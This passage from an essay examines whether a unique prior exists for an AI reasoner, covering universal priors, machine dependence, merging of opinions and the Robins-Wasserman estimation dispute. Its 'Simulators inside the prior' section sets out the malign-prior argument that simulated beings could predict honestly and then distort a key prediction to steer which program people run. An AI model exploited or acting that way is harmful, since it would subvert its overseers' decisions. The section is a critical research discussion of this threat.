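where c is the length of the program that makes U imitate V, and does not depend on x. Swapping U and V gives a similar limit in the other direction. Two universal machines can therefore disagree about the complexity of something by a fixed number of bits at most. If the thing is very complex, such a disagreement is small in proportion.

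From dominance Solomonoff derived a limit on how badly the universal prior can predict. Let K now be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes the true source's probabilities. M gives any data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true source gives them. Over all the predictions the agent will ever make, then, it can fall behind the true source by a total factor of 2ᴷ at most, which is K × ln 2 in natural logarithms. A standard inequality shows that a prediction whose probability is off by d costs, on average, at least 2d² on this scale. The squared errors therefore add up to no more than half of K × ln 2:

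total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K, or about 0.35 × K

(Rathmanner and Hutter give a figure twice as large because they count the error on both possible values of each bit.) If the true source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 347. Suppose the right probability for the next bit is 70% and the agent says 20%. The error is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so on average the agent can make at most about 1,386 errors of that size, however long it keeps predicting.

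This result is remarkable for a method that starts with no knowledge of its subject and assumes only that some program can compute the source's probabilities. However, it limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. A source might behave simply for centuries and then switch to something new. The switch makes the source more complex, which raises the limit on total error, and the extra errors can come whenever the switch happens.

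### How much the choice of machine matters

Suppose two universal machines can each simulate the other with a 1,000-bit translation program. A source that takes K bits to describe on one machine takes at most K + 1,000 on the other, so changing machines raises the limit on total error by at most 347. This hardly matters for an agent that makes billions of predictions. But the weight of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit, so before any data, the probabilities of the same hypothesis under the two machines can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

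The table compares the two effects. The last column uses the medical test from the first section, in which each positive result multiplied the odds of disease by nine.

| Length of translation program | Most it can add to the limit on total error | Largest factor between the two prior probabilities | Positive tests in a row needed to outweigh that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.35 | 2 | 1 |
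| 10 bits | 3.5 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 100 bits | 35 | about 10³⁰ | 32 |
| 1,000 bits | 347 | about 10³⁰¹ | 316 |

Defenders of the universal prior tend to quote the second column, and critics tend to quote the third. Both are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the agent can tolerate a few hundred errors before it needs to be accurate.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, by the physicist Markus Müller, gives an extreme example. Müller starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses. The ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller then defines a second machine that prints s if the first bit of its input is 0. Otherwise, it runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the input. The second machine is still universal, because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs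 with one extra bit added, yet it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

The limit on total error is at most 0.35 higher for the second machine than for the first. This is less absurd than it sounds, because an agent using the second machine would give up on s as soon as one bit of real data contradicted it.

A bias about something that hasn't happened yet is much harder to correct. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Some universal machine has a very short program for "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot next door at this moment", and on that machine the friend's estimate is reasonable. Another program might follow ordinary physics until some future date, after which the sun never rises again. Until that date it makes the same predictions as ordinary physics, so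 the sunrises seen so far haven't changed the odds between the two programs, which are still those set by the choice of machine.

Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only when somebody designs them on purpose, but large differences also occur between languages that people use for fun. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) lists the lengths of some very short programs for Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule. The program takes 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The longest version is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, longer than the shortest, so their weights differ by a factor of 2⁷²⁰, which has more than 200 digits. The shortest is presumably written in a language with commands that suit grids, but choosing built-in commands is an ordinary part of designing a language.

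Sunehag and Hutter show the same effect with an apple, an orange and a carrot. If the first bit of the code separates fruit from vegetables and a second bit separates the two fruits, the carrot gets a probability of 1/2 and each fruit gets 1/4. If the code has three symbols and each object gets its own, each object gets 1/3. The probabilities we get from the principle of indifference therefore depend on how we divide up the code, just as they depended earlier on how we divided up the outcomes.

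A preference for simple hypotheses rules out surprisingly few priors until we choose a code for measuring simplicity. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) reports that if a prior gives every hypothesis on a finite list some positive probability, then there is a code in which weighting hypotheses by length gives the same prior to within a factor of two. For the lottery player who was born 90% sure of holding the winning ticket, we can write a code that names the player's own ticket with one bit and each of the other hundred million or so with 30 bits. The weights are then 1/2 for the player's ticket and about one in a billion for each of the others, so the player is preferring the simplest hypothesis in that code. An objective Bayesian who calls this prior irrational needs a reason to reject the code.

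### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that some machines are natural and others are contrived. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that a machine is natural if we can write a short interpreter for it on a standard reference machine. Müller's second machine fails this test because any interpreter for it would have to contain the million random bits of s. A programming language with a long, complicated string built in under the name "j" would also fail. The command "print j" looks short, but translating it into a processor's basic instructions requires including the whole string.

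The test needs a reference machine that everyone agrees on, and there isn't one. We could pick the most natural machine, but Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this is circular. They also have to decide what counts as short. They think the question may have no philosophical solution, and that having some fixed standard matters more than having the best one. Elsewhere in the same work they call the universal prior "completely objective", which is hard to reconcile with a standard adopted for convenience.

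Müller tried to do without the reference machine, reasoning that contrived machines should be hard for other machines to imitate. His second machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second.

To turn this into a measure, Müller used the fact that a computer that has read one bit of its input behaves from then on like some other computer. We can therefore move at random among the universal computers by tossing a coin to choose each bit. (If only one of the two bits leads to another universal computer, we choose that one.) Getting from an ordinary machine to a contrived one takes a long and exact series of tosses, so we should rarely arrive there. If the share of time spent at each computer settled down to the same value from any starting point, these shares would be natural probabilities for the computers.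 Averaging the computers' priors with these weights would give one prior that didn't depend on anybody's choice of machine.

Unfortunately the shares don't settle down. Müller built an endless chain of universal computers to prove it. The first computer in the chain reads one bit, the second reads two, the third reads three, and so on. If all the bits are zeros, the traveller goes back to a fixed universal computer. If not, the traveller moves on to the next computer in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first computer, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, and it shrinks so fast that the chance of never leaving is

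1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …, or about 0.29

A traveller who enters the chain may therefore wander along it forever, and no set of fixed shares exists. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each member mostly turns into a slightly altered copy of itself.

Smaller families of computers can have stable shares. In one of Müller's examples, a particular input string resets every computer in the family to the same state. But someone then has to choose the family, and Müller shows that the choice is never unique. Relabelling the outputs of every computer in a family with stable shares by a fixed computable rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s, produces another family with stable shares. The new family assigns the relabelled strings the same probabilities that the old family assigned to the originals.

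This matters because the strings have to describe something. In Müller's example of a box of gas, one physicist might record the positions of all the particles and then their velocities, while another records the velocities first. Each record is a relabelling of the other, and nothing in mathematics makes one of them correct. If we treat all such relabellings alike, infinitely many strings must have the same probability, which can only be zero. The principle of indifference failed over an infinite list for the same reason.

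Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The theorem covers only his own method, and the wider conclusion rests on the argument about relabelling. Still, anyone who thinks a natural machine exists has to explain why one way of writing things down is better than another. In his later work on the foundations of physics, *Law without law* (2017), Müller tells the reader to choose any universal machine and keep it fixed.

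Physics might supply a reason to prefer one reference machine over others. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that could emit it, and a device's prior probability falls exponentially as its volume grows. Nobody has to choose a programming language, since the laws of physics determine which devices are possible.

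The formula still leaves several choices open. A number in it, λ, sets how quickly the probability falls as volume increases. A device 10 units larger than another is about 22,000 times less probable when λ is 1, but only about 150 times less probable when λ is 1/2. Özkural calls 1 the unbiased choice but allows that there may be physical reasons for a smaller value. He also offers six alternatives to volume, based on a device's energy or on its energy multiplied by time, and they need not rank messages in the same order.

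Özkural also acknowledges practical drawbacks. Science has no complete account of how the universe computes at the lowest level, and a description in terms of elementary particles is a hopeless starting point for human-scale problems unless we add a good deal of other knowledge. An AI setting its first prior also doesn't yet know the laws of physics, which is the same problem that the physical models of Bertrand's chord face.

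Solomonoff seems not to have wanted a canonical machine. According to Özkural, he found one that he considered objective but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was a desirable and necessary part of the method. On that view, someone who chooses a machine is recording what they already know.

### Whether past knowledge makes the choice harmless

Rathmanner and Hutter give a more practical reply, that the choice of machine makes a serious difference only when the agent has little data. A real agent never needs to start that way, because we can give it everything people have observed so far, perhaps all of scientific knowledge, before asking it to predict anything. New data then come at the end of a very long string, where nearly all reasonable machines should make about the same predictions.

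They support this with a limit on future errors. After the agent has seen some data, the limit depends on the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who already has that data (plus a small term for the amount of data), rather than on the source's full complexity. For example, a source might show the same complicated picture again and again, and the picture might take about a million bits to describe. At the start, the limit on total error is proportional to a million. Once the agent has seen the picture, the rest of the source can be described as "show that again", and the limit falls to almost nothing.

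If we choose the universal machine before the data, enough relevant data will outweigh the machine's bias. But however much data we have, somebody could afterwards construct a universal machine that predicts anything they like to come next. A designer who picks a standard programming language for ordinary reasons and then feeds in a library has chosen the machine first, so for that designer the reply is a good one and Müller's second machine is not much of a worry.

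It works less well for questions that past knowledge doesn't settle. In the picture example, the future repeats the past, but Rathmanner and Hutter point out that if the future is very different, the old data help little and the limit stays almost as high as it was at the start. Even a large amount of data may do little to settle a particular question. A library of astronomy contains records of vast numbers of sunrises, and every one of them fits both ordinary physics and a program in which the sun stops rising next year. We reject that program because it needs extra code for the exception. It does need more code on most machines, but a 1,000-bit difference between machines is easily enough to cover a date and an instruction to stop.

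Matolcsi similarly objects that appeals to unlimited evidence don't help him decide now whether to go into the next room, or give him anything to say to his friend about Bigfoot. An advanced AI would often have the same problem, because the consequences of a new technology, or of its own actions, may have few precedents. An agent's actions also affect which data it sees, so a prior based on a bad machine may lead it to avoid the experience that would correct its beliefs.

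Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that agents with a great deal of shared data can start from different machines and end up with similar beliefs. That may be enough for a designer, but it is an argument that a unique prior is unnecessary rather than a way to establish one.

### Simulators inside the prior

The universal prior favours short programs regardless of how long they take to run, so some strange hypotheses count as simple. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that it gives high probability to some data that would be extremely hard to compute, which doesn't match what most people mean by simple. He proposed a "speed prior" that favours data that can be computed quickly.

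In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that much of the universal prior's weight might belong to programs containing intelligent beings who want to influence whoever uses the prior. Xu's 2020 essay sets out the argument in detail.

Suppose we use the universal prior to predict what a certain person will type next. One program that does this simulates our universe from the beginning and then picks out the typing. The laws of physics may be quite short. Most of the program's length goes to the address, which has to identify one keyboard on one planet at one time, out of everything that ever happens.

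Another program simulates a different universe with very simple laws. If it runs for long enough, life may evolve there and produce a civilisation with enormous computing power. Its members could work out that their universe is simple, so programs that simulate it and read bits from some easily described place carry a lot of weight in the universal prior. They could then take control of that place. By simulating other universes, they might find people who use the universal prior to make important decisions, and write accurate predictions of those people's data there. The program would not need to contain the address of the keyboard, because the simulators would have found it themselves.

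As long as the simulators predict correctly, the evidence can't count against them. When an important decision came up, they could change the prediction to get an outcome they wanted. Xu's example is the decision about which program to write and run next, where the simulators might try to make us choose one that serves their values.

A roundabout program can be shorter than a direct one. Xu illustrates this with an imaginary language that works like Python, except that the programmer has to type every character ten times. The language also has a command that runs ordinary Python. For almost any program of a reasonable length, the shortest version uses that command and writes the rest normally. If the tenfold language had a safety feature, the shortest programs would usually bypass it. In the same way, the shortest program for our data might produce it by simulating somebody else's universe.

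Xu roughly estimates that the rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 6 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life 8, and instructions for reading out a cell 2. He widens the total of 16 bytes to a range of 10 to 1,000, but guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to specify that someone is using this version of the universal prior to make this important decision. Simulators can also ignore any universe where influence would be worthless to them. Xu thinks perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a machine that suits the simulators, and one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on these cases would give them a further 30 to 40 bits, or a factor of between a billion and a trillion.

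These figures are guesses, and the one for the starting pattern is especially doubtful, since nobody knows how to specify a pattern in the Game of Life that leads to intelligence. The argument depends on the simulators' program being shorter than the best honest program, not on any particular figure, but we have no good estimate of either length.

An arbitrary choice of machine is merely untidy for a statistician, but it makes the problem worse in this argument because others could exploit it. Simulators would do best to target people whose machine happens to give the simulators' own universe a short program.

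Two objections are fairly easy to answer. The first is that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one that is always honest. This would be true if the cheating were written into the code, but here it comes from the simulated beings' plans and adds no bits. The second is that rival simulators with different aims would cancel one another out. Xu replies that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one especially simple universe may have most of the influence under any given machine. Different simulators would also care about different decisions.

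A more serious objection is that nothing inside the simulators' universe shows them which cells the program reads, or whether it reads any, just as we can't tell which part of our own universe somebody might be recording. Defenders of the argument answer that the simulators could send their message through many likely places at once. Only a tiny fraction of the programs containing the simulators would read from the right place, but that is also true of programs that simulate our universe, which have to read from the right keyboard. Such a program might also save bits by replacing the keyboard's address with an instruction to find people who are using the universal prior. Defenders and critics disagree about which description would be shorter, and nobody has calculated it.

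Another objection is that the simulators exist inside a computation the predictor is running, so they have less computing power than the predictor. The forum discussion *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* suggests that they could succeed only if understanding the prior well enough to control it took much less computing power than using it. One participant replied that such gaps are common, because methods of solving the same problem often vary enormously in efficiency. That seems plausible for the rough approximations people might actually use. No computer can calculate the exact universal prior, so the simulators would have to predict it by reasoning about it in general terms. A speed prior might help, since it would penalise a program that runs a whole universe for billions of years, but it would also penalise the honest program that simulates our own universe from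 the beginning.

One can also accept the conclusion and deny that anything has gone wrong. If the best account of our evidence gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, then we and the AI should believe it. Cole Wyeth describes having held this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He thought that reasoning with the universal prior was simply reasoning properly, so the prior's probabilities should track reality and not be unduly open to attack. He later partly changed his mind.

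In an earlier post on the argument, Matolcsi wrote that the part about Solomonoff's prior was "not particularly load-bearing". He argues that moments when one decision could shape the future of a civilisation are very rare, but that an advanced civilisation could simulate millions of them with little computing power if it simulated only one person's experience. Anyone who seems to be living through such a moment should therefore suspect that they are in a simulation. Matolcsi adds that the simulators might make these copies to influence the predictions of people outside the simulation who reason in this way.

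In his 2026 essay, Matolcsi says that the simulation problem and the arbitrary choice of language both affect every formal prior he can think of. He says the same of the assumption that some program produces everything we observe, which excludes worlds that no program can describe. If he is right, replacing program length with another formal prior wouldn't solve the problem. His argument relies on assumptions about what distant civilisations would do with their resources. Giving those assumptions a low enough probability would block the argument, but that probability would also have to come from a prior.

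Matolcsi himself mostly acts as if he were outside any simulation. He doesn't claim that this is more probable, and for such questions he prefers to ask which action to take instead of assigning a probability. A designer who wanted an AI to behave the same way would have to specify which hypotheses it should set aside when it acts, and program length would not determine which ones those are.

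## The view that no unique prior is needed because evidence corrects it

Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed subjective Bayesianism between the 1930s and the 1950s, held that there is no canonical prior and that an agent may start from any coherent one. People who start from different priors will disagree at first, but shared evidence should bring their beliefs closer together. If that is right, the designer of a Friendly AI needs only a reasonable prior and enough data. The argument is strongest for an agent that only observes, because an agent whose actions determine what it sees may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior.

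### How shared evidence produces agreement

Suppose three agents watch the same coin. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a coin with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). An agent with this belief predicts as if it had already seen a heads and b tails, so its probability of heads on the next toss is a ÷ (a + b). Each new heads adds one to a, and each new tails adds one to b. The first agent starts at Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior. The second starts at Beta(20, 2) and expects mostly heads. The third is certain that the coin is fair.

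| Evidence so far | First agent, Beta(1, 1) | Second agent, Beta(20, 2) | Third agent, certain the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 30 heads in 100 tosses | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 300 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 heads in 10,000 tosses | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The second agent's prior counts for as much as 22 tosses, so it still matters after 100 real tosses but hardly matters after 1,000. The third agent assigns zero probability to the coin being biased, so no number of tosses will change its belief.

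The first two agents start with different numbers, but both think the order of the tosses is irrelevant, so each gives the same probability to every sequence of ten tosses with exactly three heads. De Finetti proved that an agent who thinks this about an endless series of tosses must reason as if the coin had a fixed, unknown probability of heads and the agent had a prior over it. This let him explain how people learn from frequencies without assuming that probabilities exist independently of people's beliefs. But an agent who suspects that the coin will behave differently after a certain date does not treat the order as irrelevant, and it may learn something quite different from the same tosses.

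In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result. Let P and Q be the probabilities of two agents, and measure their disagreement by the largest gap between them on any event:

d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

Suppose Q gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P. Then the first agent assigns probability 1 to d shrinking to zero as the two agents update on the same growing stream of evidence. If P also gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under Q, both agents assign probability 1 to this outcome. This is called the merging of opinions, and it covers every event, including claims about the whole infinite future.

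The condition is more demanding than it looks. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 30% of the time, and another has a uniform prior over all possible percentages. Both think any finite sequence of heads and tails is possible. If the first agent is right, the two will soon make nearly the same prediction for the next toss. But a uniform prior gives any exact percentage probability zero, so they will always disagree about whether the long-run frequency is exactly 30%.

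Universal priors do meet the condition. Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that each of them dominates all the others, so none gives zero probability to what another treats as possible. Their defenders can therefore say that the choice of programming language eventually stops mattering, though the theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. Savage did not expect complete agreement and was content to leave some disagreements between honest, careful people unresolved.

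### Why no argument can replace the prior

We can see what is wrong with the third agent's prior, but we couldn't convince the agent with any number of tosses. Yudkowsky made a general argument of this kind in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A Bayesian who began with a uniform prior over the proportion of red balls would give the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Yudkowsky pointed out that another mind could obey Bayes' rule just as strictly and arrive at 2/7.

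Agents with different priors can arrive at the same 2/7 but respond differently to later evidence. One agent might start at Beta(2, 14) because it expects few red balls. If each ball is put back after it is drawn, and the draws reach 400 red and 100 white, this agent will give red a probability of 78% and the first Bayesian will give it 80%. Another agent might be certain that the barrel started with six balls of each colour and that nobody puts them back. After four reds and one white, two of the seven remaining balls are red, which also gives 2/7. If a seventh red ball then appears, an event to which this agent gave zero probability, updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

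Yudkowsky thought of minds as physical systems. For any machine that accepts an argument, an engineer could build a very similar one that rejects it, so no argument can compel every possible mind. He concluded that the designers of a Friendly AI can't leave out some principle and trust the AI to recognise it as reasonable, because the AI contains nothing separate from its code that could review the code and overrule it.

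Some philosophers conclude that Bayesian reasoning must be arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that they are imagining a reasoner who starts with no assumptions and is then convinced of everything else. He argued that removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* traces the reasons for expecting the sun to rise. We expect it because the sun has risen before, and we trust the past because we prefer simple theories, but we would then need a reason to trust simple theories. He thought we could examine such principles only with the minds we already have, using their existing standards as critically as possible.

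He also imagined creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a method that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, and their beliefs can be coherent. In *a priori*, Yudkowsky separated the question of how to persuade such a reasoner from the question of why simple theories work. He answered the second by saying that we live in an orderly universe.

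This is a good defence against the charge that only Bayesians make assumptions, but it is a problem for the view that evidence corrects the prior. Evidence can correct an agent only if the agent's prior already allows it to learn, so a designer can't accept just any coherent prior and rely on data to correct it.

### When the posterior misses the truth

Two agents can come to agree and both be wrong, but Joseph Doob proved a companion result about truth in 1949. Roughly, if the evidence is rich enough to identify the truth, an agent gives probability 1 to its own beliefs converging on it. For estimating a coin's bias, or any well-behaved problem with a fixed number of unknowns, the agent's beliefs will in fact converge on the truth as long as its prior gives some probability to every region around the truth, however small the region.

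However, Doob's theorem allows exceptions, as long as the agent's own prior gives them a total probability of zero. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a critical forum post, explains that these exceptions can include a great many possible truths when a problem has infinitely many unknowns. In David Freedman's 1963 example, an agent sees a series of whole numbers and has to learn how probable each number is, so it has infinitely many probabilities to estimate. Freedman constructed a prior that gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true probabilities, and proved that the agent would still become more and more certain of a particular wrong set of probabilities.

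This can happen because a hypothesis may be nearly right about all the common outcomes but make the rare ones far too improbable. It then loses a lot of weight each time a rare outcome occurs. If the only hypotheses near the truth that the prior gives weight to are like this, they can end up with less weight than one that is worse on the common outcomes but better on the rare ones.

Freedman's prior was artificial, but in 1986 he and Persi Diaconis found a more natural example. An agent measures a quantity repeatedly. It knows that the errors are symmetric around zero but doesn't know the shape of their distribution, so it uses a bell-shaped prior for the quantity and a standard flexible prior for the shape. For some error distributions, the posterior never settles on the true value. Nearly all its weight keeps shifting between the area near a value that is too high and the area near one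 that is too low as the data come in. The plain average of the measurements would converge on the true value.

Many priors do work in problems like these. In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz gave a condition under which the posterior concentrates on the truth, at least in a fairly weak sense of closeness. The prior must give positive probability to hypotheses whose expected logarithmic penalty, as defined in the maximum-entropy argument, is as close as we like to that of the truth. Statisticians choose priors to satisfy conditions of this kind. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* objects that a subjectivist has no obvious reason to do so, because the prior is supposed to record what the agent believes, and those beliefs may not meet the condition. An AI with a prior over the whole world would have infinitely many unknowns, so its designers would have to check whether more data would correct its prior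 rather than assume that it would.

### Whether Bayesians must be certain of success

Doob's result also means that an agent with a terrible prior is just as certain of reaching the truth as an agent with a good one. The philosopher Gordon Belot accused Bayesians of a kind of arrogance for this reason in 2013.

An agent that watches an endless stream of 0s and 1s illustrates the problem. It gives a probability of 1/2 to the stream coming from a fair coin, and spreads the other 1/2 over all the streams in which the 1s eventually stop. Suppose someone feeds it 0s until it is fairly confident that the 1s have stopped, then an irregular mixture until it changes its mind, then 0s again, and so on forever. The 1s never stop, but the agent keeps returning to the belief that they have.

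The agent gives zero probability to the whole set of streams that would mislead it like this forever. Belot proved that such streams are typical, in a standard topological sense, for open-minded agents, meaning agents that further data could always push either way. A Bayesian must therefore be certain of avoiding a failure that most streams, in this sense, would produce. Such streams can still be improbable, since a fair coin will almost surely produce a stream on which our agent succeeds. But this offers little reassurance to someone who doesn't already trust the agent's probabilities.

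Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the certainty comes from an optional rule called countable additivity. Under this rule, if the possibilities in an infinite list exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. As Shackel noted, the rule also prevents an infinite list of hypotheses from sharing probability equally. De Finetti rejected the rule and would have allowed a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every ticket has a probability of zero and some ticket is certain to win.

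A Bayesian who rejects countable additivity can be uncertain whether its beliefs will converge on the truth. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1/2 to a bell never ringing and 1/2 to it ringing one day, with no day more likely than any other. Each silent day rules out a possibility that had zero probability, so the agent stays at 1/2 however long it waits. If the bell never rings, the agent will never become more confident of that. The agent gives this outcome a probability of 1/2, so it can't be certain of converging.

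Elga's reply answers the charge that Bayesians have to be certain they will learn, but the agent with the bell is modest about its chances because it has given up a guarantee of learning. That guarantee comes from the theorems of Doob and of Blackwell and Dubins, which both rely on countable additivity and do not hold in general without it.

### A problem that natural priors solve too slowly

Even a prior that eventually leads to the truth may take far too long to do so. The forum post *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* describes how its author kept hoping for a single prior for the whole world through three years of a statistics PhD. An example on the statistician Larry Wasserman's blog, and a simpler one that it inspired, changed the author's mind.

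In the simpler example, we draw 100 cancer patients at random and 80 survive. Most people would conclude that about 80% of all cancer patients survive. Because survival depends on a patient's genes and medical history, a thorough Bayesian would instead put a prior on the survival rate of every kind of patient and calculate the average from those priors.

As an extreme case, suppose there are a million equally common kinds of patient, and the agent gives each kind's survival rate an independent uniform prior. The agent is then more than 99.9% sure from the start that overall survival is between 49.9% and 50.1%, even though it seems to be ignorant about everything. This is because an average of a million independent quantities hardly varies.

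The 100 patients will almost certainly all be of different kinds. Each survivor raises the estimated survival rate for one kind from 1/2 to 2/3, and each death lowers it for another from 1/2 to 1/3. The estimate of overall survival rises from 50% to 50.001%. Under this prior, the chance of 80 or more survivors was about one in two billion, but the agent cannot use Bayes' rule to conclude that its prior was a mistake.

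A more realistic prior would assume that similar patients have similar survival rates, but according to the post, this doesn't help much. If the assumption is weak, the estimate stays close to 50%. If it is strong enough for the agent to learn quickly, the agent must believe that nearly all patients have the same chance of survival.

The author then tried a prior that picks the overall survival rate first and the rates for particular kinds around it. With this prior, the agent learns the average about as quickly as it would learn about a coin. But someone might ask about survival among patients who meet some complicated genetic condition. An ordinary statistician can average survival over the patients who meet any such condition, while the Bayesian may need a prior designed for that question too. The author doubted that anyone could write one prior for all the questions a reasonable scientist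 might ask.

### The dispute between Robins and Wasserman and their critics

Wasserman's example, which goes back to 1997 work by James Robins and Yaakov Ritov, adds unequal sampling. *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models* (Robins, Hernán and Wasserman, 2014) describes a health insurer that wants to know what fraction of its patients will have a heart attack within a year. An epidemiologist has already followed 5,000 people, deliberately including more of those who seemed at high risk. We know each person's chance of selection and 300 of their risk factors.

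Suppose that 500 people have a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 500 have a 4% risk, so that 120 of the 1,000 will have one. The epidemiologist follows 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group. We would expect 80 heart attacks among the 400 high-risk people in the study and four among the 100 low-risk people. The plain average is 84 out of 500, or 16.8%, which is higher than the true rate of 12%.

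The Horvitz-Thompson estimate corrects this by dividing each case by the person's chance of selection, so the 80 cases count as 100 and the four count as 20. The total is 120 out of 1,000, or the correct 12%.

With only two groups, a Bayesian could estimate the risk in each and get the same answer. But 300 risk factors, even if each is just present or absent, allow about 10⁹⁰ kinds of patient, and the study will include almost none of them. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate doesn't require the risk for each kind. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a margin of error that holds however complicated the risks are. If everyone has at least a 20% chance of selection, the estimate for 1,000 people will be within 21 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. That margin is too wide to be much use, but it shrinks at a known rate, to about 2 points for 100,000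 people.

A Bayesian can't easily use the chances of selection. They are known constants, so they multiply the likelihood of every hypothesis about heart attacks by the same amount and cancel out. Robins and Ritov proved that no estimate that ignores them can have a guarantee of this kind. At any sample size, such an estimate will be badly wrong for some pattern of risk.

The remaining option is a prior in which the chances of selection carry information about risk. Robins and colleagues argue that this would often be dishonest. If the insurer hired the world's leading heart expert, the expert would learn nothing about heart disease from the choices of a less knowledgeable epidemiologist. Someone who knew less could first ask the epidemiologist for every opinion behind those choices, and after that the choices would add nothing. Robins and Wasserman accept that a carefully built prior can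 imitate the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. They call this "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would bother when the original estimate is available.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 research agenda, wrote the longest reply under *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, using the username So8res. He compared Bayesian reasoning to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics. Engineers can't build one and use many tricks in real engines, but this doesn't refute the theory. He thought Bayesian probability similarly describes how a reasoner with unlimited computing power should think, and he was happy for limited reasoners to use any statistical tool that works. He conceded that finding something like a prior for a real AI was "a massive open problem which the Bayesian framework sheds little light on".

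Soares then recast the Robins and Wasserman problem as a treasure hunt. A company digs at random points on an island, and we want to know how much treasure the island holds. Our spies report on some of the digs, and we know how likely the spies are to succeed at each point. Soares argued that a few reports should hardly change our estimate if we think treasure at one point indicates nothing about the rest of the island. He also doubted at first that the Horvitz-Thompson method would converge on the right answer, but another participant pointed out that it does.

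Soares then decided that a guarantee for every possible island amounted to preparing for an opponent who could hide the treasure where the spies were least likely to succeed. An agent that took this possibility seriously would have a prior linking treasure to the spies' chances, and it would learn from those chances. His critic answered that the problem arises without an opponent, and does so constantly in research on cause and effect. The blog post *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), which defends Bayesian methods, supports the critic with an everyday example. If older people answer their phones more often than younger people, a telephone poll will overstate the popularity of anything older people like.

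Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Inverse Probability Weighting*, Datta and Polson (2026) tested a Bayesian estimate that assumes the risks for different kinds of person come from a common distribution. They simulated samples of 100 people from a population with 1,000 kinds. When the chance of selection was unrelated to risk, the Bayesian estimate's average squared error was three to eight times smaller than that of the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. When selection was related to risk, the Bayesian estimate had a bias that more data do not remove. In the heart example, it would settle at 16.8% instead of 12%.

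Another method groups people with similar chances of selection. In Datta and Polson's simulations, it did better than Horvitz-Thompson in both situations. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Christopher Sims, whom Robins and Wasserman were answering, had proposed a Bayesian version in which the groups are based on the chances of selection. Robins and Wasserman call this kind of prior frequentist pursuit.

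*On that example of Robins and Ritov* treats arguments about Bayesian purity as a waste of time. It starts from an ordinary posterior, uses the known sampling scheme to estimate what a complete sample would have looked like, and roughly recovers the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. The match is close only if the prior for each group is wide. This attitude seems sensible for a statistician, who can notice how the sample was drawn and adapt the analysis. An AI that relied on one prior for everything would need a prior that already handled such cases, or some way of noticing that its prior didn't.

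Soares's comparison with the Carnot engine doesn't fill this gap, because physicists can say exactly what the ideal engine is. Another participant in the discussion was losing faith in the Bayesian ideal because nobody had worked out what an ideal prior would represent or how to construct one. If nobody could, Bayesian theory might not be a suitable ideal.

### Universal priors that a computer could use

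A universal prior might avoid these difficulties, since all universal priors merge with one another as evidence accumulates. No computer can calculate one exactly, so the usual reply is that an AI could use an approximation. Neth argues that the appeal to merging conflicts with the appeal to approximation, because the approximations need not merge.

The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, one can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the prior predicts. If the prior makes a 1 more likely than a 0, the next bit is a 0. A computer can produce this sequence because it can calculate the prior. But the prior never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and the whole sequence a probability of zero. Every computable prior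 therefore rules out at least one sequence that a computer could produce, while an exact universal prior rules out none.

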